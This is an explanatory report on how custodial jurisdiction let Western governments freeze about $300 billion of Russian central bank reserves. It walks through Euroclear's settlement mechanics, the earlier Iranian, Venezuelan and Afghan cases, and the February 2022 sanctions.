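# Custodial jurisdiction and the freezing of Russian central bank reserves

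## How a state's reserves are held abroad and who can block them

The Central Bank of Russia owns about $300 billion of foreign assets that it has been unable to use since February 2022. Days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the G7 countries and their allies banned transactions with the bank, which cut it off from about half of its foreign exchange reserves, according to *Seizing central bank assets?* (Ferrari Minesso, Krahnke and colleagues, 2025). The assets were entries in the books of institutions outside Russia, mainly one in Belgium, and those institutions stopped carrying out the bank's instructions. When the bank announced a lawsuit in December 2025, it complained that it could not manage funds and securities "that belong to it" (The Moscow Times, 2025).

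A custodian is an institution that holds securities or cash for someone else and records who owns them. The custodial jurisdiction is the state whose law binds the custodian, so that state can order the custodian to block the assets or hand them over. The EU has used this power to freeze Russia's reserves and take the income they produce, but as of December 2026 it had not confiscated the reserves. The same power would apply to any fund that holds money or shares for people in several countries, including the funds some researchers have proposed for sharing the gains from AI.

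### What reserves are and why they lie abroad

Foreign exchange reserves are the deposits and securities in other countries' currencies that belong to a central bank. Gold usually counts towards a country's total reserves as well. A central bank can sell reserves to support its own currency when the exchange rate falls, or use them to supply dollars and euros for imports and foreign debts. A rule of thumb from the decades after the Second World War was that reserves should cover three months of imports. Many countries now hold much more than that, partly because their central banks have bought foreign currency to keep their own from rising.

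Deposits suit reserves that a central bank may need at short notice, while securities, mostly bonds, usually earn more and suit reserves it does not expect to spend soon. In *Not All Foreign Exchange Reserves Are Created Alike*, Chenard, Eichengreen and colleagues (2026) collected central bank reports from 109 countries, not including China, and found that securities now make up almost two-thirds of foreign exchange reserves, up from one-third a quarter of a century ago. They attribute about a third of the increase to reserves beyond what the usual adequacy measures require.

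Foreign currency and foreign bonds both tie their owner to institutions abroad. Apart from banknotes, euros exist only as entries in banks' books, and large euro payments go through the euro area's central banks. A French government bond is also an entry, in the books of a central securities depository. The depository is at the top of the chain of custody. Issuers register whole bond issues there, and it keeps the final record of who holds them.

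In the 1960s and 1970s, traders in New York and London could no longer move paper certificates fast enough, so depositories were set up to store the certificates and record changes of ownership as account entries. The bank J. P. Morgan set up Euroclear in Brussels in 1968 to settle trades in dollar bonds outside New York. It chose Belgium partly for its politically neutral government and stable law, according to *Central Securities Depositories and Geopolitical Risks* (Havrylchyk, 2025).

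### A purchase of €1 billion of French bonds

Suppose a central bank outside the EU pays €1 billion for French government bonds with a face value of €1 billion. The bonds mature in one year and will pay 3 percent interest then. The buyer has a securities account and a cash account at Euroclear Bank, the company in the Euroclear group that serves international clients. Euroclear Bank has a securities account at Euroclear France, the depository in Paris that keeps the record of the bonds, and a euro account at the National Bank of Belgium.

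The buyer first moves €1 billion to Euroclear Bank in Brussels. Its previous bank pays the money into Euroclear Bank's account at the National Bank of Belgium, and Euroclear Bank adds the same sum to the buyer's cash account. At this stage the buyer has a deposit, which is an unsecured claim on Euroclear Bank.

If the seller holds its bonds through a French bank, the purchase changes the records in both France and Belgium. Euroclear France moves the bonds from the French bank's account to Euroclear Bank's. At the same moment, €1 billion moves from Euroclear Bank's account at the National Bank of Belgium to the French bank's account at the Banque de France. Euroclear Bank then deducts €1 billion from the buyer's cash account and adds the bonds to the buyer's securities account. If the seller were another client of Euroclear Bank, only Euroclear Bank's own books would change.

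| Stage | Whose books | Change in bonds | Change in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | National Bank of Belgium | none | Euroclear Bank +€1bn |
| | Euroclear Bank | none | buyer +€1bn |
| Purchase | Euroclear France | French bank −€1bn, Euroclear Bank +€1bn | none |
| | National Bank of Belgium | none | Euroclear Bank −€1bn |
| | Banque de France | none | French bank +€1bn |
| | Euroclear Bank | buyer +€1bn | buyer −€1bn |
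| Maturity | Euroclear France | Euroclear Bank −€1bn | none |
| | National Bank of Belgium | none | Euroclear Bank +€1.03bn |
| | Euroclear Bank | buyer −€1bn | buyer +€1.03bn |

After the purchase, Euroclear Bank holds the bonds in a pool with its other clients' bonds from the same issue. Belgian law gives each client a right of co-ownership in the pool rather than ownership of particular bonds. The client can assert that right only against Euroclear Bank, according to Euroclear Bank's *Rights of Participants to Securities deposited in the Euroclear System* (2017). The client can also claim directly against the issuer for interest or in the issuer's bankruptcy, but for a foreign issuer this depends on the issuer's own law. Although the bonds are recorded in Paris, Belgian law places the buyer's entitlement in Belgium because Euroclear Bank keeps its register there.

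When the bonds mature, the French Treasury pays €1.03 billion, the bonds cease to exist, and the buyer's legal position changes. Janis Rosewick, an analyst at the National Bank of Belgium, explains in Financial Forum's *Euroclear Bank ICSD sancties Rusland risico's financiële bijdrage* that securities never enter Euroclear Bank's own estate, but cash does, and Euroclear Bank then owes the client the same amount. If Euroclear Bank went bankrupt, clients could recover their bonds from the pool, but a client with cash would be one of its creditors.

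Normally this phase is short, because the client buys new bonds or sends the money elsewhere. Under a freeze the client can do neither. France keeps paying its debts, and Euroclear Bank in Brussels adds the payments to a balance that the client cannot touch. Philip Zelikow, a historian and former US diplomat, writes in *A Fresh Look at the Russian Assets* (2025) that more than 90 percent of the Russian securities at Euroclear had matured into cash by late 2024. He adds that the Belgian decree protecting securities ceased to apply at that point. This is slightly overstated, because according to Euroclear Bank, one article of the decree still stops its creditors from attaching the cash that issuers pay in.

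At the end of 2025, €195 billion of Euroclear Bank's €222 billion balance sheet, or 88 percent, related to sanctioned Russian assets, according to its *Annual report 2025*. That amount was equal to about 1 percent of the roughly €21 trillion of assets the bank kept in custody, which do not appear on its balance sheet. The Russian amount had grown to €202 billion by the end of June 2026, according to Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026), and to €204 billion by the end of September, according to RIA Novosti's *Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026). These totals include the assets of other sanctioned Russians; Zelikow puts the central bank's share at about 90 percent.

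### Four points at which a state can intervene

A central bank that buys a French bond through an account in Brussels depends on the issuer, a chain of custodians, a settlement system for the currency, and the courts that would hear a dispute. A state with authority over any of these can interfere with the bank's use of the bond. Most of these are in the EU. If the bank had bought US government bonds through the same account, the US would have authority over some of them.

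| Point | What a state can do there | French bond at Euroclear Bank | US government bond at Euroclear Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Withhold interest or repayment | France | United States |
| Custodian | Order it to refuse the owner's instructions or to hand over the asset | Belgium and the EU; France for the depository in Paris | Belgium and the EU; United States for the institutions there through which Euroclear Bank holds the bond |
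| Settlement system of the currency | Stop payments | EU, through the euro area's central banks | United States, through the Federal Reserve and US banks |
| Courts | Order a party within their reach to pay or not to pay | Belgium; France for the depository in Paris | Belgium; United States for the institutions there |

Among the custodians in a holding chain, the one closest to the owner gives a state the most precise control. Euroclear Bank holds its clients' bonds with local depositories, such as Euroclear France, in omnibus accounts, which are shared accounts in Euroclear Bank's own name. Euroclear France's books therefore list Euroclear Bank as the account holder, not the foreign central bank. If the French government withheld repayment on that account, or ordered Euroclear France to block it, the action would also affect every other client with bonds in the account. Euroclear Bank can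 single out one client, and EU sanctions regulations bind it directly because it is a Belgian company.

A block on the currency also works through accounts. For bonds in France and most other euro-area markets, Euroclear Bank pays and receives euros through the National Bank of Belgium, according to Euroclear Bank's *CPMI-IOSCO Disclosure Framework 2022* (2023). The purchase above would run on TARGET2-Securities, a settlement platform that the Eurosystem oversees (National Bank of Belgium, 2024). The Eurosystem consists of the European Central Bank and the national central banks of the euro area. For other currencies, Euroclear Bank uses foreign central banks or correspondents, which are commercial banks that give it access to a country's payment system. It stopped using its rouble account at ING Bank in Moscow on 1 March 2022, according to a notice published by Markets Media (2022).

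Courts have less power over reserves than governments do. Belgian law forbids creditors to attach securities accounts at Euroclear Bank (have a court block them as security for a debt). Sovereign immunity, the rule that protects one state's property from another state's courts and enforcement measures, gives central banks further protection. Sometimes more than one court can hear a dispute. Euroclear Bank's contract with its clients allows disputes to go to the Brussels courts without excluding others, whereas clients of Euroclear France must sue where it has its registered office, according to Euroclear's *Rights of Clients to Securities deposited in the ESES CSDs* (2017). A judgment is also of little use if there is nothing to enforce it against. In May 2026 a Moscow court ruled for the Russian central bank in its claim against Euroclear. The following month Euroclear asked a Belgian court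 to block enforcement, Landauro reported in the Reuters article *Euroclear sues Russian central bank over €220 billion damages claim*.

### When the currency and the custodian point to different states

Dollars that an investor keeps in Brussels remain in the American financial system. In Zelikow's example, Euroclear owes the Russian central bank a dollar balance that came from the bank's bonds. Euroclear can keep the matching dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and lend them to the Federal Reserve each night for interest. Belgium has authority over Euroclear's debt to the Russian bank, while the United States has authority over the dollars Euroclear would use to pay it.

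The New Lines Institute (2025), an American think tank, also concludes that once the bonds had matured, the states that issue the currencies gained jurisdiction alongside Belgium and the EU. Zelikow estimates that in late 2024 the Russian central bank's cash at Euroclear included about $12.5 billion in the United States, £23 billion in Britain and CA$19.5 billion in Canada. He reconstructed these figures himself because governments have published little about where the money is. He also advocates a plan for several governments to move the cash into an international trust, which would be easier if they had wider jurisdiction.

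His example shows that the United States could stop Euroclear from using its dollars, but not that it could settle what Euroclear owes Russia. The account in New York is in Euroclear's name, and its balance may mix Russian money with money from other sources. If the American government took dollars from it, Euroclear would still owe the Russian central bank the full amount under Belgian law, and would bear the loss unless Belgium or the EU cancelled the debt. Euroclear can also change which state can block the cash. According to its annual report, it places the cash with the central bank that issues the currency where it can, and where it cannot, one of its options is to swap the money into euros.

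### Deposits and gold

A direct deposit with a foreign central bank involves a shorter chain. The owner has a claim on the institution that issues the currency, so one state, or for the euro one group of states, controls both custody and settlement. Russia held some reserves this way. On 25 February 2022 the European Central Bank confirmed that euro-area national central banks held part of them, according to Central Banking's *Some Eurosystem central banks hold Bank of Russia assets, ECB says*.

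A state that stores gold in a foreign vault depends on a custodian to release it, although the gold has no issuer that could refuse to pay and owning it requires no settlement system. The country where the vault stands can forbid the custodian to release the bars, and its courts can decide whose orders the custodian must follow. Ferrari Minesso and colleagues collected 117 cases of sanctions on central bank assets from 1914 to 2024 and found that most concerned gold, not bonds. Unlike frozen bonds, frozen gold never matures or pays interest, so no cash builds up in the custodian's accounts. This difference later became important for Russia's reserves.

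None of the four kinds of intervention can reach gold while a state stores it at home. But to pay for imports with it, a central bank must sell it for currency, which again involves a foreign bank and a foreign state. Gold stored in Russia made up 21.7 percent of the country's reserves in June 2021, according to Russian central bank figures that Statista reproduced. Another 13.8 percent was in China, safe from Western sanctions but not from a freeze by the Chinese government.

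### Freeze, confiscation and the taking of proceeds

A state that controls a custodian can freeze the assets, confiscate them, or take the proceeds they generate. A freeze forbids transactions without changing ownership. EU texts call a freeze on central bank assets "immobilisation", which Ferrari Minesso and colleagues consider the more exact word because the order goes to financial institutions and does not alter the owner's title. Confiscation, or seizure, transfers ownership without the owner's consent. Taking the proceeds leaves the frozen assets, the principal, with their owner but diverts what the custodian earns by investing the cash they have turned into.

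| Measure | Ownership | Access | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Stays with the owner | Owner cannot sell, withdraw or pledge the asset | Interest and repayments on the bonds build up as blocked cash; the custodian keeps what it earns on that cash |
| Confiscation | Passes to the state or to someone it names | Owner loses it for good | Goes to the new owner |
| Taking of proceeds | Owner keeps the principal | Principal stays blocked | The state takes what the custodian earns on the cash |

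In the earlier example, a freeze leaves Euroclear Bank owing the central bank the €1.03 billion that France pays at maturity, including €30 million of interest. If Euroclear Bank places that sum with another central bank at 2 percent, it earns €20.6 million in a year. A government can take these proceeds without reducing the €1.03 billion debt. To confiscate the principal, it must redirect the €1.03 billion and also extinguish the owner's claim, or Euroclear Bank would have to pay twice. Lifting a freeze restores the owner's position almost entirely, but confiscation is hard to undo once a government has spent the money, which is one reason lawyers dispute whether international law permits it.

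Writers disagree about whether taking the proceeds is a mild form of confiscation. Rosewick says it is not, because Euroclear Bank pays its clients no interest on such cash, so the earnings belong to Euroclear Bank and the EU is collecting a contribution from a Belgian company. Zelikow calls the measure an expropriation of Euroclear's earnings and thinks its legality is too doubtful for it to last. Rosewick's reasoning fits the way banks generally treat deposits, in which the depositor owns a claim and the bank owns whatever it makes with the money. But the Russian central bank, unlike an ordinary depositor who receives no interest, cannot take its money to another bank.

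## Earlier freezes and seizures, and disputes over who acts for the owner

Governments froze central bank assets many times before 2022. They confiscated such assets less often, almost always during a war or in the settlement after one. In a few disputes, the state that controlled the custodian went beyond blocking the owner's instructions and chose who could give instructions for the owner.

### A century of cases

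Ferrari Minesso and colleagues compiled the fullest record, a database of 117 freezes and seizures since 1914. They searched newspapers and journals of the time as well as later histories. For each case, they recorded whether it was a freeze or a seizure, the target, the country or coalition that acted, the method, the legal basis, the circumstances, the beneficiary and the duration. Most earlier databases start after 1945 and group asset freezes with other financial sanctions, such as cuts in aid.

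Deciding which cases to include in the database sometimes required judgement. During the First World War, tsarist Russia shipped gold worth about $330 million to London, and Britain kept it after the Soviet government repudiated Russia's debts. The database omits this case because the gold was apparently collateral for arms purchases, which gave Britain a contractual right to it. It also omits Spain's Civil War gold shipments to Moscow, which mostly paid for weapons for the Spanish government.

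Freezes were almost twice as common as seizures. If every case fits one of the two categories, there were roughly 75 freezes and 40 seizures. Nearly all the seizures took place while the countries concerned were at war, or under a settlement such as a peace treaty.

Cases from the Second World War strongly affect the ratio. During the war, the United States alone targeted the central bank assets of at least 34 countries under a law on trading with the enemy. If each country counts as one case, this single American programme accounts for nearly 30 percent of the database. But the finding about when seizures happened would hold even if the wartime cases were given less weight.

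Ferrari Minesso and colleagues also found no wartime case in which a country outside the conflict seized a belligerent's central bank assets to rebuild a third country. Some lawyers and economists have proposed doing this with Russia's reserves. In the nearest parallel, Portugal, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland, which were neutral in the Second World War, blocked German gold and reserves shortly before the war ended and liquidated them after Germany had lost.

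### Gold in wartime

The oldest case in the database is a confiscation by Russia. At the end of 1916 the National Bank of Romania moved its gold to Moscow, out of reach of the German and Austro-Hungarian armies. The Russian government guaranteed the gold's safe transport, storage and return. Lenin's government seized it in January 1918, after Romanian troops had entered Bessarabia, a border region that both countries wanted.

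The Romanian bank puts the loss at 91.48 tonnes of gold. In the early 1920s the Soviet government offered to recognise Romania's sovereignty over Bessarabia if Romania gave up its claim to the gold, but Romania refused. The bank kept the gold on its balance sheet until 1944, and Romania still asks for it back.

Governments in the First World War mostly took the private property of enemy nationals. Britain's 1939 law extended the definition of an enemy to foreign states, which brought central banks within its reach. Britain sold the property of Germany and its allies to help pay for the war, and kept what remained under the reparations agreements that followed. It blocked the property of countries that Germany had occupied, such as Norway and Belgium, and released it intact after the war.

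The United States also blocked the gold of occupied countries to keep it from Germany. In 1941, enemy states owned only $24 million, or about 1 percent, of the foreign gold blocked in the United States.

An episode in March 1939 had shown why an owner might need such protection. Days after German troops entered Prague, the Czechoslovak national bank, now under German control, ordered the transfer of about 23 tonnes of its gold in London to Germany's central bank. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Swiss-based bank owned by central banks, held the gold in its account at the Bank of England and carried out the order. A freeze would have stopped the transfer, which the gold's legal owner had ordered through officials acting under duress.

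Officials who decided against confiscation usually gave practical reasons. The German administration debated from 1940 to 1943 whether to liquidate enemy property and chose to preserve it. Many officials reasoned that Germany would have to pay compensation if it lost the war and could keep the property anyway if it won. They also feared retaliation against German property abroad.

When Britain froze Argentine assets during the 1982 Falklands War, the deputy governor of the Bank of England faced questions about London's future as a financial centre. He replied that "there are clearly risks that we have to run", but thought careful administration and international support would protect the city's position.

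In 1989 the US Congress considered a bill to use frozen Vietnamese assets to pay Americans with claims against Vietnam. Richard Newcomb, who ran the Treasury office that administers sanctions, opposed it. He argued that a permanent transfer of title would hinder an eventual settlement and could make foreign investors doubt that their capital was safe in the United States. The bill did not pass. Newcomb's office had an interest in keeping frozen assets available for bargaining, but the United States had already used them that way with Iran.

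### Iran: frozen assets exchanged for hostages

On 4 November 1979 Iranian students occupied the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Ten days later Iran announced that it would withdraw its money from American banks. President Jimmy Carter responded the same day by blocking the Iranian state's property under American control, including that of its central bank, Bank Markazi. The order covered about $12 billion. Ferrari Minesso and colleagues calculate that the frozen dollar reserves made up almost 4 percent of the world's foreign exchange reserves, a larger share than Russia's in 2022.

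Some of the assets were at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and some at American banks' offices in the United States. The largest part was deposited at American banks' foreign branches, mainly in London. Bank Markazi sued in London, arguing that English law governed those deposits and that an American president could not block them. The two governments settled before the English courts decided the question.

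Nobody disputed who could act for Iran. A revolution had replaced the country's government earlier that year, but the United States accepted that Bank Markazi still owned the assets and that its new management could sign for them. The two governments did not trust each other, however, so Iran did not want to free the hostages before it had its money, and the United States did not want to release the money until they were free.

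Algeria mediated between the United States and Iran, and on 19 January 1981 it issued the declarations known as the Algiers Accords, which both governments accepted. The accords relied on escrow, in which a third party holds assets and releases them only when agreed conditions are met.

The third party was Algeria's central bank, which opened an account at the Bank of England. On 20 January the United States moved the assets at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the deposits from the foreign branches, $7.955 billion in total, into that account. The central bank could pay the money out only after Algeria's government certified that the 52 hostages had left Iran. They left the same day, and the central bank then divided the money.

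| Destination | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Bank of New York | $3.667 billion | To repay loans that groups of banks, including American ones, had made to Iran |
| A second escrow account at the Bank of England | $1.418 billion | To cover other debts and interest that Iran and American banks disputed |
| Iran | $2.870 billion | For Iran to use freely |

Iran therefore recovered about a quarter of the $12 billion at once. Its bank creditors did better, because the agreement required Iran to repay them immediately from its frozen deposits.

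Other Americans had claims, mostly companies that had lost contracts or property in the revolution. Many had sued in American courts and attached Iranian assets there. The Accords obliged the United States to cancel the attachments, end the lawsuits and send the claims to a new tribunal in The Hague. One of the companies, Dames & Moore, challenged this, but the US Supreme Court ruled in July 1981 that the president had the power to do it. Each government appointed three of the tribunal's nine judges, and those six chose the other three.

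A separate escrow account made sure that successful American claimants would be paid. A subsidiary of the Dutch central bank held it, and the first $1 billion came from Iranian deposits at the American banks' domestic offices. Iran had to refill the account whenever the balance fell below $500 million. The account covered only awards against Iran, and the United States provided no similar security for awards against itself.

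The tribunal awarded American claimants more than $2 billion in total, so Iran's duty to refill the account mattered. Iran stopped refilling it in 1992, and in 2000 the tribunal ruled that this broke the agreement. The escrow had worked well for the initial deposit but could not ensure that Iran added more.

### Venezuela: two boards and the gold in London

In the Venezuelan case, unlike the Iranian one, two boards each claimed to act for the central bank. The Bank of England stores about 31 tonnes of gold for the Central Bank of Venezuela. In 2018 it declined a request to withdraw some of it, citing anti-money-laundering rules, according to IntelliNews' *Venezuela's Bank of England gold to be routed through US Treasury accounts* (2026). At that time the only board was the one in Caracas, under President Nicolás Maduro.

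In early 2019 Britain recognised Juan Guaidó, the head of the opposition-led National Assembly elected in 2015, as interim president of Venezuela because it regarded Maduro's 2018 re-election as illegitimate. Guaidó then appointed his own board for the central bank. The board did not control the bank's offices or staff in Caracas, but it claimed the right to manage the bank's assets abroad.

In May 2020 Maduro's board asked the Bank of England to sell some of the gold, saying Venezuela needed the money for the pandemic. The Bank refused, and Maduro's board sued. A custodian that receives conflicting instructions has good reason to wait for a court, because if it obeys people without authority to act for the owner, it may still owe the owner the assets.

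The English judges asked whom the British government recognised as Venezuela's president, and did not try to decide who had won the election or who actually governed the country. The High Court ruled for Guaidó's side in July 2020, but the Court of Appeal set that ruling aside three months later. It thought the government might have recognised Guaidó as the rightful president while accepting that Maduro held the office in fact, in which case Maduro could still appoint the board.

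The Supreme Court rejected this reading in December 2021. Under the one-voice principle, British courts must accept the government's statement about who a foreign country's head of state is, and the Court found the statement on Guaidó clear. It also held that British courts should not question whether his appointments were valid under Venezuelan law.

But Venezuela's highest court had declared those appointments void, so the case went back to the High Court. After a four-day trial, the High Court ruled against Maduro's side in July 2022, according to JURIST's *UK High Court rules disputed Venezuela President Maduro cannot access gold* (2022). It refused to give effect to the Venezuelan judgments because they were based on the premise that Guaidó was not president, which contradicted the British government's position. The Court of Appeal agreed in June 2023.

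Britain's recognition of Guaidó therefore kept Maduro from the gold without any British order to freeze it. The United States used recognition similarly. In January 2019 the State Department certified that Guaidó could control Venezuelan government and central bank accounts at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and other insured American banks.

This kind of control depends on having a rival to recognise. In December 2022 the 2015 Assembly itself voted 72 to 29, with eight abstentions, to dissolve Guaidó's interim government, according to Digital Money Box's *Disputed Venezuelan Gold Worth $1.8B in Bank of England Vaults Remains Uncertain*. The deputy Freddy Guevara warned that the country's foreign assets might lose their protection, but they did not. The Assembly set up a new body to look after them, Britain continued to deny that Maduro was the legitimate president, and the court rulings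 stayed in force.

Neither side obtained the gold. Its value rose from about $1.95 billion in 2020 to roughly $3.6 billion in January 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Venezuela asks UK to release Bank of England gold for earthquake relief*.

That month American forces captured Maduro, and Delcy Rodríguez became interim president. Yvette Cooper, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that Britain's position had not changed. City AM's *Future of Bank of England's Venezuelan gold back in spotlight* reports that she described the gold as a matter for "independent decisions" by the Bank of England, but said that the aim of a transition to democracy guided the government's approach to recognition. The Bank had little independence in this matter, because the courts had already tied its choice of customer to the government's view. The United States was willing to work with Rodríguez if she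 met its demands.

Caracas needed the gold more urgently after two earthquakes on 24 June 2026. In July Rodríguez asked Britain to release it. In August her side agreed with representatives of the 2015 Assembly, in talks supervised by the United States, to recover the gold together and spend the money on reconstruction.

Ramón López, one of the Assembly's negotiators, said that the money would pass through accounts at the US Treasury and that international firms would audit the spending. IntelliNews noted that Venezuela's oil revenue already took this route and that the United States released it to Caracas at its own discretion. If the gold money did the same, Venezuela's access to it would depend on the American government instead of on British recognition.

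By late October Rodríguez was complaining of "the theft of our gold", according to Jamaica Observer's *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold* (2026). On 7 December the two Venezuelan delegations announced that they both recognised the board in Caracas as the only legitimate authority over the gold. They said they had formally notified the British court and told Chris Elmore, a British foreign office minister visiting Caracas. Elmore's account of his visit mentioned democracy and human rights but not the gold, according to Europa Press' *Gobierno y oposición pactan que el Banco Central de Venezuela disponga* (2026).

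The agreement removes most of the reason for the lawsuit. If the backers of both boards name the same people, the Bank of England runs much less risk of taking instructions from the wrong ones. But only some of the Venezuelan opposition joined the talks, and the earlier judgments still stand. The gold was still in London when the delegations announced the agreement.

### Afghanistan: half the reserves moved to Switzerland

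In the Afghan case, the United States recognised no government. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, American financial institutions held about $7 billion belonging to Da Afghanistan Bank, the central bank, most of it at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The Taliban soon controlled the central bank's headquarters but had no recognised authority over its American accounts.

President Joe Biden formally froze the money by executive order on 11 February 2022. That day the US Treasury licensed the transfer of up to $3.5 billion for the benefit of the Afghan people. The order left the other half frozen while American claimants pursued it in court, according to SIGAR (2024), the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction.

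A licence lets a bank carry out a transfer, but someone still has to order it on the owner's behalf. To establish who could do so, the United States used section 25B of the Federal Reserve Act, as it had for Guaidó. This section lets the secretary of state certify who has authority over a foreign state's account. A bank that follows that person's instructions has no further liability to the account's owner, which removes the risk of paying twice that ordinarily makes custodians cautious.

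The State Department certified two Afghan economists. Anwar ul-Haq Ahady had been governor of the central bank and finance minister. Shah Mehrabi, a professor at a college in Maryland, sat on the central bank's governing body, the Supreme Council. The department objected to the word "selected" and told SIGAR that it had "identified" and "certified" the two men, but SIGAR saw no practical difference. Tom West, the American special representative for Afghanistan, said publicly that "this was not an open and democratic process".

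SIGAR also found that a previous employer had dismissed one of the men for allegedly misrepresenting his credentials. The State Department did not know this when it gave him joint authority over $3.5 billion.

The two men had the money transferred to the Fund for the Afghan People, a foundation set up in Geneva in September 2022. Ferrari Minesso and colleagues call the American action a prominent seizure outside a war, although elsewhere in the paper they list Afghanistan's assets as frozen. Both descriptions have some basis. Half the money left the central bank's ownership without the consent of the people running the bank. But under American law the owner's authorised representatives ordered the transfer, and the fund's long-term purpose is to return what it does not spend to the central bank. The United States could move the assets without declaring them confiscated because it chose the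 representatives.

The fund keeps its assets at the BIS, which transferred the Czechoslovak gold in 1939. The bank's founding treaty protects deposits from seizure, which makes it harder for creditors or a single government to reach the money. Four trustees control the fund's spending: Ahady, Mehrabi, a US Treasury official and a Swiss diplomat. Every payment needs a unanimous vote, though a trustee may abstain. The United States gave up direct authority over the custodian but can still veto any payment.

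SIGAR acknowledged that the veto could help keep money from the Taliban, but the veto also makes it easy for the fund to do nothing. By September 2023, a year after its creation, the fund had spent some of its interest on running costs but nothing on Afghans. Ahady told SIGAR that the board had been less active than its members expected but had protected the assets.

The US Treasury and State Department have said they will not support returning the money to the central bank until the bank is free of political influence, has adequate controls against money laundering and terrorist financing, and accepts outside monitoring. They also require an outside assessment of the bank's needs. When SIGAR wrote, the bank's three most senior officials were Taliban leaders under US and UN sanctions. SIGAR suggested that Congress ask for more precise conditions, because it was unclear what political independence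 could mean with those officials in charge.

Critics have also questioned whom the trustees represent. Black Agenda Report, a left-wing American publication that regards the assets as stolen, points out that Afghan women have no seat on the board. It also cites a July 2024 board statement that some of the money might go to the Asian Development Bank.

The Afghan Fund had apparently still paid out little or nothing by the end of 2025. Its assets grew from $3.94 billion to $4.11 billion that year, according to its accounts (Afghan Fund, 2026). That is an increase of about 4.3 percent, close to what safe short-term dollar investments earned.

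The board has moved slowly. After its ninth meeting, in June 2025, it planned to meet again that autumn, according to the Afghan Fund (2025), but it did not hold its tenth meeting until June 2026, in Washington. There the trustees approved policies on payments and conflicts of interest, the last two parts of the fund's internal controls. The conflict-of-interest policy was overdue. SIGAR had asked whether Mehrabi, as a member of the central bank's council, could vote on returning money to that bank, and the fund's rules at the time did not answer the question.

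The $3.5 billion that stayed in the United States has also proved hard to use. The claimants include families of people killed in the attacks of 11 September 2001. These families hold court judgments against the Taliban, but to collect from the reserves they had to persuade a court that the central bank's property could be used to pay the Taliban's debts.

George Daniels, a federal judge in New York, rejected this in February 2023, ruling that the central bank had sovereign immunity. He added that treating its money as the Taliban's would amount to recognising the Taliban as Afghanistan's government, which only the president can do. Non-recognition therefore kept both the Taliban and its creditors from the reserves. The claimants appealed, and in January 2024 SIGAR wrote that what happened to this half still depended partly on the courts.

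## The freeze of February 2022 and the dispute over confiscation

On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the leaders of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the European Commission pledged to stop the Russian central bank from using its reserves to soften the effect of sanctions. The reserves they agreed to block were much larger than the Afghan reserves President Biden had frozen fifteen days earlier. The pledge appears in the European Commission's *Joint Statement on further restrictive economic measures* (2022), along with one to cut some Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system for international payments. The leaders did not mention confiscation or compensation for Ukraine.

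### From a promise to a ban in two days

The first aim was to weaken the rouble. To defend it, the Russian central bank needed other banks to buy its dollars and euros with roubles. An American official told reporters that day that the measures would "disarm" the Russian central bank by removing those trading partners (White House, *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official*, 2022). The official said the rouble had already lost 15 percent and that the central bank had intervened that week for the first time since 2014.

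The governments had not yet settled the legal form of the measures. When a reporter asked whether the United States was freezing the central bank's assets or doing something less, the official said that lawyers and officials were still working this out, and that the measures could cover both the bank's transactions and its assets.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/334* (2022), adopted on 28 February, amended a 2014 sanctions regulation to prohibit transactions "related to the management of reserves as well as of assets" of the Russian central bank, including transactions with anyone acting on its behalf. A national authority may permit an exception only if the financial stability of the EU or a member state strictly requires it, and must tell the other member states and the Commission beforehand.

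The American ban of the same day also covered Russia's finance ministry and its National Wealth Fund, a state savings fund that keeps foreign currency at the central bank. The ban immobilised any central bank assets held in the United States or by US persons anywhere, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Prohibits Transactions with Central Bank of Russia* (2022). The Treasury licensed some energy-related transactions at the same time, because the allies were still buying Russian oil and gas.

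Canada barred its financial institutions from any dealings with Russia's central bank (Government of Canada, *Canada and G7 partners prohibit Russian Central Bank transactions*, 2022). The UK government's *The Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) (Amendment) (No. 5) Regulations 2022* (2022) instead bans a type of service. Japan had not signed the statement of 26 February but soon joined the freeze.

| Government | Who must obey | What the ban covers |
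|---|---|---|
| EU | People and companies under EU law | Transactions related to managing the central bank's reserves and assets |
| United States | US persons, wherever they are | Any transaction involving the central bank, the finance ministry or the National Wealth Fund |
| United Kingdom | Anyone who knows, or has reason to suspect, who the client is | Financial services for managing foreign exchange reserves and assets |
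| Canada | Canadian financial institutions | Any transaction with the central bank |

All four bans are freezes. They apply only to people and institutions under the issuing government's jurisdiction, which helps explain how the governments could finish them in a weekend.

The United States did not put the central bank on its main sanctions list, the "specially designated nationals" list. Zelikow was still urging it to do so in January 2025. Listing the central bank would have barred American banks from managing its dollars for a foreign institution such as Euroclear without a Treasury licence.

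### What Russia owned and how much the allies reached

Russia had the world's fifth-largest reserves at the end of 2021, after China, Japan, Switzerland and India, according to BOFIT's *Russia's foreign currency and gold reserves hit record high* (2022). The reserves totalled $630.6 billion at that point and peaked at $643.2 billion on 18 February 2022. The American official told reporters that the measures would reach "all of it", but they reached about half. Finance minister Anton Siluanov put the blocked part at $300 billion out of roughly $640 billion, according to Interfax's *CBR has taken no gold out of Russia* (2022).

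The freeze left the central bank mainly with gold in its own vaults and assets in renminbi, or yuan. The June 2021 shares below come from a report on reserve management by the Bank of Russia (2022). The year-end shares come from the bank's annual overview and from Bloomberg News' *Russia Added Yuan, Euro to Reserves Before War, Cut Dollar Share*.

| Reserve asset | June 2021 | End of 2021 | After 28 February 2022 |
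|---|---|---|---|
| Euros | 32.3% | 33.9% | Blocked |
| Gold | 21.7% | 21.5% | In Russia, but closed to Western buyers |
| Yuan | 13.1% | 17.1% | Usable |
| US dollars | 16.4% | 10.9% | Blocked |
| Pounds, yen and other currencies | 16.5% | 16.6% | Mostly blocked |

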